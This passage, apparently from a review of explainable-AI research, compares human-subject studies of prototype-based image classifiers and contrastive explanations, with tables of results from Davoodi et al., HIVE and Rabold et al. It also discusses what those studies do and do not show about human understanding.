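Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise *HIVE* for hiding ProtoPNet's similarity scores and asking people for finely graded ratings. They ran three tests of their own with online participants, using photographs of birds, cars, and animals such as dogs and cats. Participants first had to pass a qualifying test without a mistake.

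1. Does the marked patch show relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else?
2. Do a prototype and the matching region of a new photograph show the same thing?
3. Which class did the model predict, given its ten highest-scoring prototypes?

| Method | Clear prototypes | Similar matches | Predicted class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
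| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW are variants of ProtoPNet. ACE, which the researchers included for comparison, collects groups of similar image patches and is not a classifier.

People guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96 per cent of the time, although they found only about 40 per cent of its matches similar. This was possible because the display gave each prototype a class number and a relative score, with the best match at 100 per cent. For the toy image used earlier, such a display would show a B prototype at 100 per cent and two A prototypes at 29 and 3 per cent, so anyone could answer "B" without looking at the pictures. In *HIVE*, participants had to judge the resemblance themselves, and they picked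 the right species only 54.5 per cent of the time.

The third test therefore shows that people can follow the final sum, but not that they know why a patch got a high score.

The test also left out images for which using only the top ten prototypes would have changed the model's prediction. For ProtoPool on birds, this excluded 88 per cent of images. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, the network gave its original answer only 39 per cent of the time. People did badly on the remaining images because each prototype came with three possible classes and the scores no longer indicated a single answer.

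Nauta and Seifert describe an earlier test by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues that shows the same effect of sharing prototypes between classes. Participants guessed which class a set of prototypes belonged to, and were right 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree. Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, while the prototypes on a path through ProtoTree also serve other classes. The gap reflects this difference and does not measure how well people understand either model's predictions.

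### Whether people see the same resemblance

None of the seven methods reached 50 per cent in the second test. Hoffmann and colleagues had found such mismatches in altered photographs, but the photographs in this test were unaltered. Clear prototypes aren't enough. People approved of nine out of ten of ProtoTree's patches, but saw the same thing in the matching region only about a third of the time.

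*HIVE* is often cited for the same point, but its evidence is uneven. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings were almost unrelated to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, which implies only about ten data points. *HIVE* also seems to treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, perhaps because rank 1 meant the best match. If so, −0.52 may reflect moderate agreement that the sample was too small to confirm. The ProtoPNet result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that people and the model judge similarity differently.

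Results also depend on how the question is asked. Ghorbani and colleagues, who developed ACE, showed people several patches of one concept and one that didn't belong. According to Nauta and Seifert, people found the odd one out in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. When Davoodi and colleagues showed two patches of one ACE concept, people called them similar only 30.6 per cent of the time. The two studies used different images, and Nauta and Seifert point out that the odd one out may be easy to spot. Still, people may be able to see a shared feature in several patches when they can't see it in two, which would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that people guessed predictions better with several patches per prototype.

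The number of prototypes in the model can also affect resemblance. While preparing their tests, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that TesNet classified the seven animal groups with about 88 per cent accuracy using only one prototype per group, but these prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. A classifier can be right whenever an image is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is not close to any of them. A person who reads "this looks like that" expects the two to look alike, so using fewer prototypes may shorten the explanation but make its matches less convincing.

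### Near misses and other contrasting examples

The studies so far mostly tested explanations built from similar prototypes. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, asked 73 people to compare four kinds of explanation for two concepts: a general rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss. The first concept was "grandfather", with a grandmother as the near miss and a grandson as the far miss. The second was Winston's arch, here with a triangular top. The near miss had touching uprights, and the far miss had both touching uprights and a rectangular top.

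Participants rated how helpful each explanation was for three purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first number in each cell is for the grandfather and the second for the arch.

| Purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the general concept | 4.97, 4.45 | 4.52, 4.70 | 2.93, 2.70 | 2.19, 2.36 |
| Understanding why a case belongs | 4.14, 4.56 | 4.70, 4.27 | 2.49, 2.74 | 2.37, 2.38 |
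| Understanding what doesn't belong | 2.95, 3.25 | 2.62, 2.73 | 4.30, 3.95 | 3.67, 3.82 |

People found near misses the most helpful for learning where a concept ends (last row), but much less helpful than rules or examples for learning what the concept is. Near misses had a clear advantage over far misses for the grandfather concept but hardly any for the arch, where the near and far misses differed only in the shape of the top block.

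When participants chose between explanations without a stated purpose, they preferred rules for the grandfather concept and examples for the arch. For either concept, they chose near misses in only about a third of the comparisons that included them. But when Rabold and colleagues offered combinations of two explanations, people preferred an example with a near miss for the arch, choosing it in about 80 per cent of its comparisons. For the grandfather, they preferred a rule with an example.

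This supports adding a close contrast to a typical case when the concept is visual and the question is about its boundary, but it doesn't support showing a very dissimilar prototype, which resembles a far miss. Nobody had to classify a new arch afterwards, so the study measures only what people believed would help them.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested contrasting examples on a larger scale, with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had tried to draw, such as a cat. Others saw drawings from the classes that the network rated most similar to their own drawing.

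When the network failed to recognise a drawing, examples from the intended class made people feel they understood the network better and think it more capable. Examples from the confusable classes didn't always improve their opinion, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. This counts against contrasting examples only if the aim is to make people think well of a system. Someone deciding when to rely on it may benefit from seeing those limitations, but the study's measures of perception can't show whether they do.

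Contrast may help people learn. Goyal and colleagues altered a region of an image so that the model's prediction changed. Nauta and Seifert report that people learned a classification task better when they saw such images as well as representative training examples. The altered images are generated counterfactuals, so the result may not hold for prototypes of the other class.

### What people like and what helps them

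In a large survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues, which Nauta and Seifert summarise, participants preferred examples to the other styles of explanation for image classification. People also like having an explanation at all. On average, participants in *HIVE* said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if its accuracy were 6.2 per cent higher for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent higher for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars.

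People asked for the largest gain in accuracy where mistakes do the most harm, but they were still willing to give up a good deal of accuracy for explanations. In the same series of studies, they accepted most of the wrong predictions that came with an explanation. Their preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations would protect them from wrong predictions.

Ratings of individual explanations can overstate or understate how useful the explanations are. In a study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, the 15 participants considered only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying a class. Yet people had guessed ProtoPNet's classes almost perfectly. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how well they could simulate the model.

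People may also overestimate their own understanding. In *HIVE*, participants rated how well they understood a method at 3.8 on average (just below "good") after finishing the task, and at 3.5 after learning how they had done. Several wrote that they had expected a better result, and nobody wrote that they had expected a worse one.
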